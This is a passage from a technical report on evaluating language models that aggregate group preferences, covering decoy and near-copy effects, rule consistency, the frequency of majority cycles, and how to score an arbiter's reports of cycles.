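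Longer lists caused larger shifts. With 255 options, most of them from unrelated subjects, the typical shift reached 1.02, and accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent. Asking a separate yes/no question about each label almost removed the dependence on the list, with shifts below 0.02 for up to 128 options. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking the model to choose from the list, so an evaluator who scored only menu independence would have preferred the less accurate method.

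The study covers one version of one model on a task with correct answers. Rajput and colleagues used a language model, not people, to write the paraphrases and check the similar labels, and they did not test dominated options. The study's method would also work for an arbiter, but its percentages are little help in estimating how often an arbiter changes its pick between projects that people disagree about.

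### Decoys in hiring decisions

In an earlier experiment, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested dominated options on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. They asked both models to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing post, one applicant had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while another had six years of clinical decision-making and three of patient care. The prompt described the two skills as equally important. The researchers then added a decoy with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, who was worse than the first applicant on both skills but had more patient care experience than the second.

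The researchers averaged the results over every order of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampled GPT-4 100 times per order. The decoy raised the first candidate's chance of selection for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where an effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the candidate it was meant to help. A decoy worse than the second candidate tended to help that candidate instead, and a decoy worse than both had little influence.

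The attraction effect violates regularity, a weaker condition than Luce's, under which adding an option never raises the probability of picking another. The model that copies a random member's favourite breaks Luce's condition but always satisfies regularity, since adding a project can't increase the number of members who favour an existing one. The attraction effect is therefore harder to attribute to a mixture of consistent preferences than a violation of Luce's condition alone.

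Even when two candidates are equally good, a decoy settles the choice in a predictable direction, which gives applicants a reason to submit a second, weaker CV under another name. In the cooperative, supporters of the insulation could propose a thinner version for the same reason. A detailed warning about the effect did not remove it on average in either model. For GPT-4, the warning reduced or even reversed the effect for some jobs and slightly strengthened it for others.

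### How near-copies distort a population's shares

Near-copies can also distort what a model learns during training. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's choices between answers to train a language model. The usual methods fit a logit model, which has the same form as Luce's rule with *v* = exp(*r*), where *r* is the reward assigned to an answer.

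Suppose half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. A logit model that matches their choices between "dog" and "cat" gives the two words equal rewards. If "feline" is added as an option with the same reward as "cat", the model predicts that each word will get a third of the choices. But dog lovers have no reason to switch, so a realistic prediction is half for "dog" and a quarter each for "cat" and "feline".

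The distortion can give a minority's answer the highest reward. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer one idea and 40 per cent prefer another, and each annotator sees two wordings of the first idea and one of the second. If the 60 per cent split evenly between their two wordings, the shares are 30, 30 and 40. To match these shares, the logit model has to reward the minority's answer more than each of the others by ln(40/30), or about 0.29. With only one wording of each idea, the shares are 60 and 40, and the majority's answer correctly gets the higher reward.

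Xu, Dong and colleagues reproduced this with a small reward model and one question, whether Robert Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and preferred GPT-4's more detailed answers to GPT-3.5's shorter ones about 70 per cent of the time. After training on pairs with one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70 per cent of the test choices. After training on sets with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, it predicted fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. If the three GPT-4 answers split their 70 per cent evenly, each gets about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

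Standard training with pairs avoids this failure, but a method called inclusive learning doesn't. It aims to produce answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. Suppose there are 10 wordings of the majority's idea and *m* wordings of the minority's. Pairwise choices of 60 to 40 teach the model to make each majority wording 1.5 times as likely as each minority wording. The majority's idea then appears with this probability:

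Majority share = (10 × 1.5) ÷ (10 × 1.5 + *m*) = 15 ÷ (15 + *m*)

With 10 minority wordings this is 60 per cent, as intended. With 100 it is only 13 per cent, even though nobody's preference has changed. An idea that takes more words to express can usually be worded in more ways, so Xu, Dong and colleagues expect such methods to favour longer answers.

An evaluator can test an arbiter for the same distortion by adding near-copies of one project and summing the probabilities that the arbiter picks each version. If the arbiter is supposed to pick projects in proportion to their first-place support, the roof insulation should keep a combined 40 per cent however many quotes for it are on the list.

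### When the menu carries information

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

A reversal can be sensible if the menu itself gives the model relevant information. Suppose the model recommends the insulation over the bicycle store, then switches to the bicycle store after the secretary adds "replace the roof" to the list. The new entry suggests that the roof is near the end of its life, so insulating it now could waste the money. The two choices violate contraction consistency, but both can be sensible because the model had different evidence each time.

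Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* examines what this requires of a test. If a system picks one of two options but switches to the other when a third is added, it is inconsistent only if the original two options are the same in both menus. Insulating a sound roof and insulating a failing one, for example, are arguably different projects.

The objection may apply to some of the results for jev-1.13.0. If a list contains "card payment" and someone adds "card payment fee", the new label suggests that the first one doesn't cover fees. Lowering the probability of "card payment" would then be a reasonable response to the change in its meaning. This could explain part of the effect of adding a label similar to the rival, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the effect of adding an unrelated news topic.

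The secretary can allow for the objection by putting the same facts in every version, including the state of the roof, so that the menu itself adds no information. She can also tell the model that a random draw decided which projects to list. Or she can mention the roof replacement in both versions and say in one that it is unavailable. If the reversal depends on the information in that entry, the model should recommend the bicycle store in both versions. This last method needs care, because Valkanova and Yordanov found that candidates whom the recruiter could not hire, as they had no work permit, sometimes shifted the choice between the others.

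Sen's objection is much weaker for a description task. If the model is given all 100 rankings and asked whether more members prefer A or B, it needs no evidence about the roof, and the answer is A whatever else is on the list. A model that changes this answer when the solar panels are added to the list has made a mistake, even though the population's preferences are cyclic.

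## Whether the model applies one aggregation rule

Suppose the secretary gives the model the same 100 rankings in two sessions and asks it to pick a project. It picks the insulation (A) in one session and the bicycle store (B) in the other. A has the most first places and B has the most Borda points, so the model may have counted correctly both times but applied a different rule in each session.

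An evaluator therefore has to test separately whether the model can apply a rule it is given and whether it can choose a rule and stick to it when it is given none.

### The additive rule and least misery

Much of the evidence comes from group recommendation, where software picks a film or restaurant for several people who have rated the options. The two rules Du used are standard in this field. The additive rule picks the option with the highest sum of ratings, and least misery picks the option whose lowest rating is highest.

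The table applies both to the test case from Du in which GPT and Claude recommended different options. (These five options are not the cooperative's projects.)

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

Moving from D to C lowers the first user's rating by three points and raises the second user's by five. The additive rule therefore ranks C above D, which makes sense only if a point means the same for both users. Least misery also requires comparable ratings, because it depends on which user is less happy.

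### Who settles the rule

Du's two rules disagree on 1,200 of the 2,000 profiles in the full set. In another 400, both users had the same favourite, and in the remaining 400, their favourites differed but the two rules picked the same option. Half of the 2,000 profiles had random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, and the other half paired users of MovieLens, a database of film ratings, who had rated the same five films.

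Each model saw every profile under three conditions. The users either left open who should choose the rule, kept that choice for themselves, or gave it to the model. The table shows how often the models committed to a single option.

| Profiles and condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree, authority left open | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Rules disagree, users keep the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
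| Rules disagree, model may choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same favourite, users keep the choice | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |
| Rules agree, users keep the choice | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |

The row for shared favourites shows that the users' instruction did not stop the models from making recommendations altogether. The last row is harder to judge because a third rule might select a different option. For example, a rule based on the single highest rating would select an option rated 10 and 0 over one rated 8 and 7, although both of Du's rules rank the second option higher. GPT's tendency not to commit in these cases is therefore not clearly a fault.

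When the models did commit to a choice on profiles where the rules disagree, they differed widely in how often their choices matched each rule. The next table gives the share of choices that matched the additive rule. Almost all the other choices matched least misery.

| Ratings and condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, authority left open | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
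| Random, model may choose | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Films, authority left open | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Films, model may choose | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

These differences are not failures of arithmetic, since all 1,500 answers were correct when Du named the rule.

Permission to choose moved Claude and Qwen towards the additive rule on both kinds of ratings. It moved GPT away from that rule on the random ratings and made no reliable difference on the film ratings. The prompt that gave permission also asked for a short explanation, so having to justify the choice may account for part of the change.

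#### One rule can look like two

Something in the profiles must influence most of Claude's and Qwen's choices between the two rules. If Claude's 43.9 per cent came from choosing at random, two runs of an identical prompt would give different answers about half the time, but in Du's repeat test they did so only 20.4 per cent of the time. Random choice would have changed Qwen's answer in about 48 per cent of cases, but it changed in only 10 per cent. GPT's 8.0 per cent, by contrast, is about what we would expect from a model that usually follows the additive rule and occasionally departs from it at random.

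A model's choices can depend on the profile in this way even if its rule stays the same. Suppose it multiplies the two ratings and picks the option with the largest product. In Du's test case it would pick D, as least misery does, because 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9. Between an option rated 3 and 10 and one rated 4 and 4, it would pick the first, as the additive rule does. An evaluator who compared it only with those two rules would report switching. The same model could also match the additive rule more often on one set of ratings than on another because the ratings are spread differently. Du's shares show that the models do not all aggregate in the same way, but they cannot establish whether any one model switches rules.

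The experiment covered pairs of users who gave numerical ratings and received one reply. The MovieLens users had rated their films separately, with no joint choice in mind. The results might differ in a negotiation between several people who describe their wishes in words.

### Carrying out a rule for a larger group

Each of Du's profiles held only ten ratings. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested four small models on 1,000 invented groups with 10 to 400 ratings each. Each prompt described one of four rules: the additive rule, least misery, most pleasure (the option with the highest single rating) or approval voting (the option with the most ratings above a threshold).

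The best of the four models, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), was almost perfect up to 80 ratings. All four became less accurate from 100 ratings upwards. Phi-4's accuracy also depended on how the ratings were laid out.

| Number of ratings | Listed by item | Listed by user | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

A likely reason is that all four rules use the ratings of one item together, so when the prompt lists ratings by user, the model has to collect the item's rating from every list. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy from 57 to 85 per cent on groups with 50 items, while asking for an explanation hardly changed it.

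Across the four models, accuracy was highest for most pleasure (82 per cent) and lowest for least misery (58 per cent), but the scoring made most pleasure easier to get right. Waterschoot and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included any of the tied winners. With eight members and whole-number ratings drawn evenly from 0 to 10, about 27 of 50 items would receive at least one 10 and tie for first under most pleasure, so a random guess would be right more than half the time.

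These models are much weaker than the ones Du tested, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the perfect score Du reports does not show that those models could handle the cooperative's 100 rankings of three projects, which contain 300 entries. An evaluator should test whether a model can apply a rule correctly to a group of the real size before interpreting a strange choice as a change of rule.

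### Explanations that don't match the recommendation

Researchers can also ask the model which rule it used. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four small models the ratings of 1,500 invented groups of four people. Without naming a rule, they asked the models to list the ten best items and explain how they had chosen them. They then compared each list with the lists that four standard rules would produce, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to the top places.

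Three of the four models came closest to the additive rule. Gemma 3 came closer to the most-pleasure rule than to the additive rule, both with 25 items (0.95 against 0.91) and with 50 (0.84 against 0.82). Yet 74 per cent of its explanations for 25 items, and 84 per cent for 50, mentioned averaging the ratings. Averaging gives the same order as adding when everyone has rated every item.

Other explanations did not state a usable rule. With 25 items, 76 per cent of Llama 3.1's explanations cited popularity without defining it. With 75 items, that share fell to 23 per cent, but 75 per cent of explanations now cited similarity between users or items. The share of Mistral NeMo's explanations that referred to diversity rose from 11 per cent with 25 items to 64 per cent with 75.

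Waterschoot and colleagues conclude that the models combine several procedures. The evidence for this is limited, because the lists contained 100 to 300 ratings, enough for small models to make many errors even with a named rule. An output that falls short of the additive ranking could therefore come from mixed criteria or from addition errors. The similarity scores are averages over many groups, so they don't show that any particular explanation was false. They are still a reason for an evaluator to infer the rule from the choices and check the explanation separately.

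### How to score rule consistency

An evaluator who can invent a rule after seeing the model's choices will always find one that fits. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, calculate that five people and three options give only 42 essentially different preference profiles, but about 3 × 10³⁵ possible rules. The evaluator therefore needs to write down a short list of candidate rules before looking at the model's answers.

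Ambuehl and Bernheim tested which aggregation rules people apply. They had 405 Swiss students choose between task assignments on behalf of groups of five workers. The students saw how each worker ranked the assignments but not what the assignments were, so they couldn't favour the tasks they liked themselves. The study used 17 main profiles, or sets of worker rankings, for which well-known rules lead to different choices. Each rule produces a distinctive set of choices over the 17, which the researchers call its fingerprint. They matched every student to whichever of 22 rules had the fingerprint closest to the student's own choices.

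Suppose a rule for ranking three options gives an option one point for each first place, *s* points for each second place and nothing for last place. With *s* = 0 the rule counts only first places, with *s* = ½ it is the Borda count, and with *s* = 1 it picks the option with the fewest last places.

| Profile | Points for C | Points for B | B wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rank C, B, A; 2 rank A, B, C | 3 | 5*s* | *s* > 0.6 |
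| 4 rank C, B, A; 1 ranks A, B, C | 4 | 5*s* | *s* > 0.8 |

Someone who picks B from the first profile and C from the second behaves as if *s* were between 0.6 and 0.8. No rule of this type allows picking C from the first and B from the second, because C gains support between the first profile and the second while B does not.

Rules with *s* above ½, which put more weight on avoiding last places than the Borda count does, fitted more than 60 per cent of the students. Few students followed the majority. In the cooperative, A would score 40 + 25*s* and B 35 + 40*s*, so B wins whenever *s* is above one third, and most of these students would probably have built the bicycle store. In a revised version, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim report that people's principles were stable across subject areas and countries.

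#### Applying the method to a model

The evaluator calculates what each candidate rule would pick and keeps only the profiles on which the rules disagree, because the others can't show which rule the model applies. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models dividing goods between people produced equitable divisions, in which everyone values their own share equally, only when those divisions were also envy-free, meaning nobody preferred another person's share. An evaluator who tested only cases where the same division met both standards could have credited the models with a concern for equitability that they did not show in other cases.

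Each rule then gets a score:

Fit = choices that match the rule ÷ all choices on profiles where the candidates disagree

The evaluator reports the rule that fits best and divides the remaining choices into those that match another candidate rule and those that match none. For Claude on Du's random ratings, with authority left open, the least misery rule fits best, matching about 54 per cent of choices. Another 44 per cent match the additive rule, and 2 per cent match neither. A fit of 54 per cent is poor because, when two rules together cover nearly every choice, one of them must match at least about half.

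It is safer to find the best-fitting rule on half of the profiles and measure its fit on the other half, because a long list of candidates is likely to contain one that fits a small sample by luck. Choices that match no candidate also need checking, since they may follow a rule missing from the list. Ambuehl and Bernheim checked for this by grouping students who made similar choices. They found only one missing rule that more than 2 per cent of the students used, and its choices differed from those of a listed rule in a single profile.

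To detect switching between rules, the evaluator needs matched cases, such as the same profile with different project names. None of the candidate rules uses the names, so an arbiter that keeps to one rule should pick the corresponding project each time.

Switching rate = matched pairs in which the two choices fit different rules ÷ all matched pairs

Only the excess over the repeat baseline is evidence that the names caused the change. The two versions must also give the same information about the options. In Ambuehl and Bernheim's study, students mostly kept their choice when another option became unavailable but still appeared in the rankings they saw. They often changed it when that option was also removed from the rankings, apparently because they had used its position to judge how strongly people felt about the others.

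### Changing the rule on purpose

A system can also change its rule for an explicit reason. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a small model on people's opinions of group recommendations to predict how fair, satisfying and agreeable a recommendation would seem. For each new group, their system calculates what each of six rules would recommend, scores each recommendation five times with the model, and uses the rule with the highest average score.

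Over 16 groups, the system chose the additive rule six times and a rule in which members take turns picking four times. It used the other four rules for the remaining six groups. It chose the "most pleasure" rule only for groups whose members had similar tastes. Four groups had two opposed camps, and the system chose a different rule for each of them.

The researchers then asked 284 people to rate the recommendations on a scale from −3 to 3. The system scored 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.61 for taking turns and 0.51 for the additive rule, but across all groups the differences in fairness between the seven methods were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). The system's advantage was clearer for groups with two camps, where it scored higher than the additive rule on fairness and consensus. This is modest evidence for adapting the rule to the group, because there were only four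 groups of each type and the raters did not belong to any of the groups.

A single rule would fit this system poorly, but the system's choices should still match when only the names change. The few differences should come from random variation in the five judgements. A high remainder with a low switching rate is therefore a sign that the arbiter's rule depends on the profile, which its users may or may not want.

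### Choosing a rule by its consistency

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose an aggregation rule without predicting anyone's opinion. The method randomly splits the voters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and compares the two resulting rankings. A pair of options counts as one disagreement if the rankings order it differently, and as half if either ranking has it tied. After many random splits, the method picks the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

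Suppose two people rank the options A, B, C, two rank them A, C, B, and two rank them B, C, A. The two candidate rules rank the options by most first places or by fewest last places. One possible split gives these results.

| Group | Order by most first places | Order by fewest last places |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C; A, B, C; B, C, A | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| A, C, B; A, C, B; B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B |

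The first-place rankings are identical, while the last-place rankings disagree about all three pairs. Berker and colleagues show that, over all splits, counting first places averages at most about 1.3 disagreements and counting last places averages at least 1.5, so the method selects counting first places.

For the cooperative, consistency doesn't decide between ranking by first places and ranking by last places. Each bloc has its own favourite and its own last choice, so any split that changes one ranking also changes the other. The two rules are exactly equally consistent, but one ranks the insulation first and the other ranks the bicycle store first. The Borda count is slightly less consistent than either, with about 1.0 disagreements per split against 0.8.

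Berker and colleagues also tried the method on real data. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both groups in every split they tried, but which rule did so varied between elections. They also compared ways of combining reviewers' scores for telescope proposals. On a scale where 1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other, ranking proposals by their average score gave a disagreement of 0.364, by their highest score 0.409, and by their lowest score 0.444.

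Ranking by the lowest score, also called least misery, did worst because the result depends on the most critical reviewer, who can be in only one of the two groups. But a cooperative might adopt least misery because it wants to protect its unhappiest member, and then this dependence is no reason to give up the rule. Consistency is a good reason to prefer one rule to another only when the members have no strong view about what the rule should protect.

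Another drawback of choosing the rule from the profile is that a project can fall in the collective ranking because some members move it up in theirs. This can't happen under the Borda count, but it can under the method of Berker and colleagues, where the new rankings may lead to a different rule that places the project lower. They found such cases to be rare in practice, but an arbiter that changes its rule with the profile carries the same risk.

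## How often real populations have cyclic majorities

When a model reports that the cooperative's preferences form a cycle, the secretary can check by counting the 100 rankings. If the model worked from meeting minutes or hundreds of written comments, she can't do this and has to judge how plausible the report is, which depends on how often real groups have majority cycles. Estimates range from well under 1 per cent to near certainty, depending on the assumed number of options and voters and how people's preferences are assumed to be related.

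### Impartial culture

The best-known figure for the chance of a cyclic majority is 8.8 per cent, for three options and many voters. It assumes an impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks one of the six possible rankings at random, with equal probability. Under the same assumption, three voters can combine their rankings in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and twelve of these produce a cycle. In six of the twelve, the voters hold one each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In the other six, they hold one each of the reversed rankings. The chance of a cycle with three voters is therefore 12/216, or 5.6 per cent.

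In a large group, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A each follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If they were independent, all three would have the same sign one time in four, as with coin flips. But nobody with a consistent ranking can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which gives any two of the margins a correlation of −1/3. The standard formula for three correlated normal variables then gives:

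Chance of a cycle = 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

In such a population every ranking is, on average, as common as its reverse, so majorities arise only by chance. With 100 voters, a margin has a standard deviation of 10, so margins as large as the cooperative's 20, 30 and 50 would very rarely occur together. Real members have read the same cost estimates and live in the same buildings, so their rankings are unlikely to be independent draws from all six possible rankings.

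Under a different assumption, called impartial anonymous culture, every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, including the one that gives every voter the same ranking. A formula by William Gehrlein, quoted in *On the likelihood of single-peaked preferences*, then gives a 5.4 per cent chance of a cycle with 100 voters and 6.25 per cent in very large groups.

More options make cycles more likely. In simulations with 25 voters under impartial culture, the share of cases in which no option beat all the others rose from 8.4 per cent with three options to 47.5 per cent with ten.

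### How shared structure rules out a cycle

If majorities of a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one person must rank the options C, A, B. This is because any two majorities of the same group share at least one person, so someone prefers both C to A and A to B. By the same argument, someone else ranks them A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, C, A. Each option is therefore ranked first by one of these three people, second by another and last by the third.

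A cycle is therefore impossible if everyone agrees that a particular option is not the worst of the three. Black's single-peaked preferences meet this condition for the middle option on the line. In 1966 Sen proposed a broader condition, value restriction, which also covers cases where everyone agrees that a particular option is not the best, or that it does not rank second. With more than three options, every set of three must meet the condition, but different sets can meet it in different ways.

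For example, suppose the insulation (A) costs the most, the bicycle store (B) costs less and the playground (C) is cheapest. If everyone cares only about how close a project's cost is to their ideal budget, the 25 members who like the playground best will rank C, B, A instead of C, A, B. B then beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so the majority ranking is B, C, A and there is no longer a cycle.

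Real preferences rarely fit a line exactly. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) built 6,000 test elections from sports results, music charts and other rankings. Only 1.3 per cent were single-peaked, and nearly all of those came from boxing.

But an approximate version of the condition is enough. If we add the margin of A over B to the margin of C over A, every ranking cancels out except C, A, B and B, A, C. The total is twice the number by which people with the first ranking exceed those with the second. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A therefore needs more people who rank C, A, B than B, A, C. If B is a compromise between A and C, the opposite is likely, even if some people rank B last.

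*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example from the 2017 Dutch election. Among 938 survey respondents, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If D66 still beat GroenLinks, a cycle would require both of these results to reverse. Only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the one strict ranking that favours both reversals, so a cycle was less likely than the narrow margins suggest.

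### Several issues at once

Cycles become possible again when people judge the options on more than one issue. If the three projects lie on a line, anyone who likes one end best must like the other end least. But if the members care about both cost and how many households benefit, the projects can form a triangle on a chart with those two axes. A member's ideal point can lie anywhere on the chart, so all six rankings are possible.

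Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, when voters can choose any point in such a space, a Condorcet winner generally exists only if their ideal points balance on opposite sides of it. Large electorates are very unlikely to meet this condition. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that, when it is not met, a cycle can extend across the whole set of options.

Despite these results, cycles can be rare when people choose between a few options. Barbaro and Kurella found that voters' ratings of parties and candidates had two or three underlying dimensions in 83 per cent of the elections they studied, yet almost none of these elections had a cycle.

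### Counts from elections and polls

| Data | Cases | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys after national elections in 59 countries | 253 elections | 0.4% |
| Sets of three parties or candidates in those surveys | 8,099 sets | 0.06% |
| Ranked-ballot elections in the United States, 2004–2022 | 189 elections | 0.5% |
| Elections in the research literature up to 2014 | 265 elections | 9.4% |
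| Online polls with at least 10 votes | not given separately | 17% |
| Online polls with at least 100 votes | not given separately | 2.1% |

The first two rows come from Barbaro and Kurella, who converted respondents' 11-point ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. The second row has five cycles because a cycle can also occur among options that lose to the overall winner.

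One cycle in 253 elections is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent, even if we treat the elections as independent. The 9.4 per cent in the older literature is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Large electorates do occasionally have cycles. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one in a poll of Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

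The online polls come from a service whose users rank options on non-political questions. They are probably a better guide to the cooperative than national elections. Cycles are less common in polls with more votes, as we would expect if many of the cycles in small polls come from narrow majorities. But larger polls may also differ in their subjects and number of options.

#### Gaps in the record

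Most elections record only each voter's first choice, which is not enough to detect a cycle. PrefLib, the main public database of rankings, held 701 elections when Boehmer and Schaar described it, but only 165 had ten or more candidates and few ties. Surveys cover more elections, but researchers have to decide what to do with ties and missing answers. Barbaro and Kurella ranked a party last for any respondent who had not rated it. Using the party's median rating instead changed the number of cycles little.

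Elections also filter the options before anyone votes. Parties choose their candidates and drop unpopular proposals, and many parties compete along a familiar left–right line. Barbaro and Kurella had to leave out most US presidential elections because the surveys asked about only two candidates. An arbiter may receive an unfiltered list of proposals, so cyclic majorities could be more common in its work than the rate of 0.4 per cent suggests.

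### Why cycles can be near certain with many options

In the paper that showed why a reward model can't represent a cyclic population, Liu and colleagues also proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of options grows. In their setting, the options are a language model's possible responses and the voters are labellers. With *n* responses and at least three labellers, the result is:

Chance of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − *c*₁ exp(−*c*₂*n*)

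Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. The theorem does not give their values, so we cannot use it to calculate how many responses are needed. The proof assumes that each labeller's strict ranking of all the responses is drawn independently of the others, under either impartial culture or a Luce model. In the Luce model, a labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to each response's weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. All the weights must lie between two positive limits that stay fixed however many responses there are. The constants then depend on these limits and on the number of labellers.

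The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it concerns a cycle anywhere in the list, perhaps among responses that nobody would choose. Twenty options contain 1,140 sets of three. Under impartial culture with many voters, about 100 of these would be cyclic on average. At the rate Barbaro and Kurella found for sets of three, the average would be about 0.7.

The cycles in the theorem also come from drawing a limited number of labellers. In the Luce model, each person is more likely to prefer the response with the higher weight, so the majority of a very large population would always prefer it and there would be no cycles. The majority of a few labellers can depart from this order by chance, especially when two responses have nearly equal weights, and near-ties become more common as more responses fall within the same range of weights.

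Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) make a similar distinction between the majority in a sample and the majority in the population sampled. They test how well the sample represents the population using preferences based on surveys instead of an assumed distribution. If an arbiter's 100 rankings are a sample of a larger membership, the arbiter could correctly report a cycle among the 100 that does not exist in the full membership.

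### When criteria vote instead of people

An arbiter may also compare options by several criteria, such as cost and energy savings, and treat each criterion as a voter. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, did this with language models' results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. On the formal logic subject, three criteria ranked three models as follows.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
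|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of criteria to find them. In one cycle, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two criteria to one. The data covered 23 models, which form 1,771 sets of three. Three random rankings of 23 models would produce about 98 cyclic sets on average, so finding at least one in most subjects does not show that cycles are unusually common. With other selections of models and criteria, the rankings were often single-peaked, and for 1,426 of the 3,486 selections tested, they were single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

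*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on a Japanese finance task and found no cycles. The 45 voters were combinations of instructions, temperature settings and accuracy measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three models by a majority. But four models form only four sets of three, and random rankings would have produced only about 0.35 cycles on average.

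The choice of criteria probably explains part of the contrast. Accuracy, speed and length measure different things, and a slower model may be more accurate, whereas the 45 voters in the finance study all measured how well a model classified the same texts. Boehmer and Schaar's data are consistent with this. In 6 per cent of all their test elections, every option lost to at least one other in a head-to-head majority vote, which implies a cycle. The share was 35 per cent among elections that ranked cities by separate indicators of quality of life.

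### How likely a reported cycle is to be real

Suppose 5 per cent of populations are cyclic. An arbiter reports a cycle in 80 per cent of these and in 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 populations, 50 are cyclic, and the arbiter reports 40 of them. It also reports 95 false cycles among the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 reports, or about 30 per cent, are correct.

Share of reported cycles that are real = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

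Here *b* is the share of populations that are cyclic, *h* is the share of true cycles that the arbiter reports, and *f* is the share of non-cyclic populations for which it reports a cycle. *h* is 80 per cent throughout the table.

| Cyclic populations | Real, if *f* is 10% | Real, if *f* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (national elections) | 3% | 24% |
| 2.1% (online polls with at least 100 votes) | 15% | 63% |
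| 5% (the example) | 30% | 81% |
| 17% (online polls with at least 10 votes) | 62% | 94% |

A model doesn't have to be very poor to have a false-cycle rate near 10 per cent. If it answers each of the three pairwise questions wrongly 10 per cent of the time, it will report a cycle for 9 per cent of populations that have a clear ranking and for 73 per cent of those that are cyclic. If 5 per cent of populations are cyclic, about 30 per cent of the cycles it reports are real. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that share to 64 per cent, provided the errors are independent. Repeating the questions does not help if the model misreads the same comment in the same way every time.

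The share of reported cycles that are real may differ between a test and real use. If half the profiles in a constructed test set are cyclic, 89 per cent of the cycles reported by an arbiter with the 80 and 10 per cent rates will be real. In national elections, only 3 per cent of the cycles reported by the same arbiter would be real.

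## Test sets with known preference profiles

An evaluator needs populations with known preferences to measure how often an arbiter recognises true cycles and how often it reports false ones. McGarvey proved in 1953 that every pattern of pairwise majorities, with or without cycles, comes from some preference profile. So any set of pairwise winners an arbiter names would be correct for some possible group of people.

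Readers can occasionally detect an error from the reported numbers alone. When 100 people rank three options and the majorities form a cycle, each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the majorities can't add up to more than 200. Reported majorities of 80, 80 and 60 must therefore be wrong. Majorities of 65, 75 and 60 are possible, and checking them requires each person's ranking.

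### Choosing the majorities first

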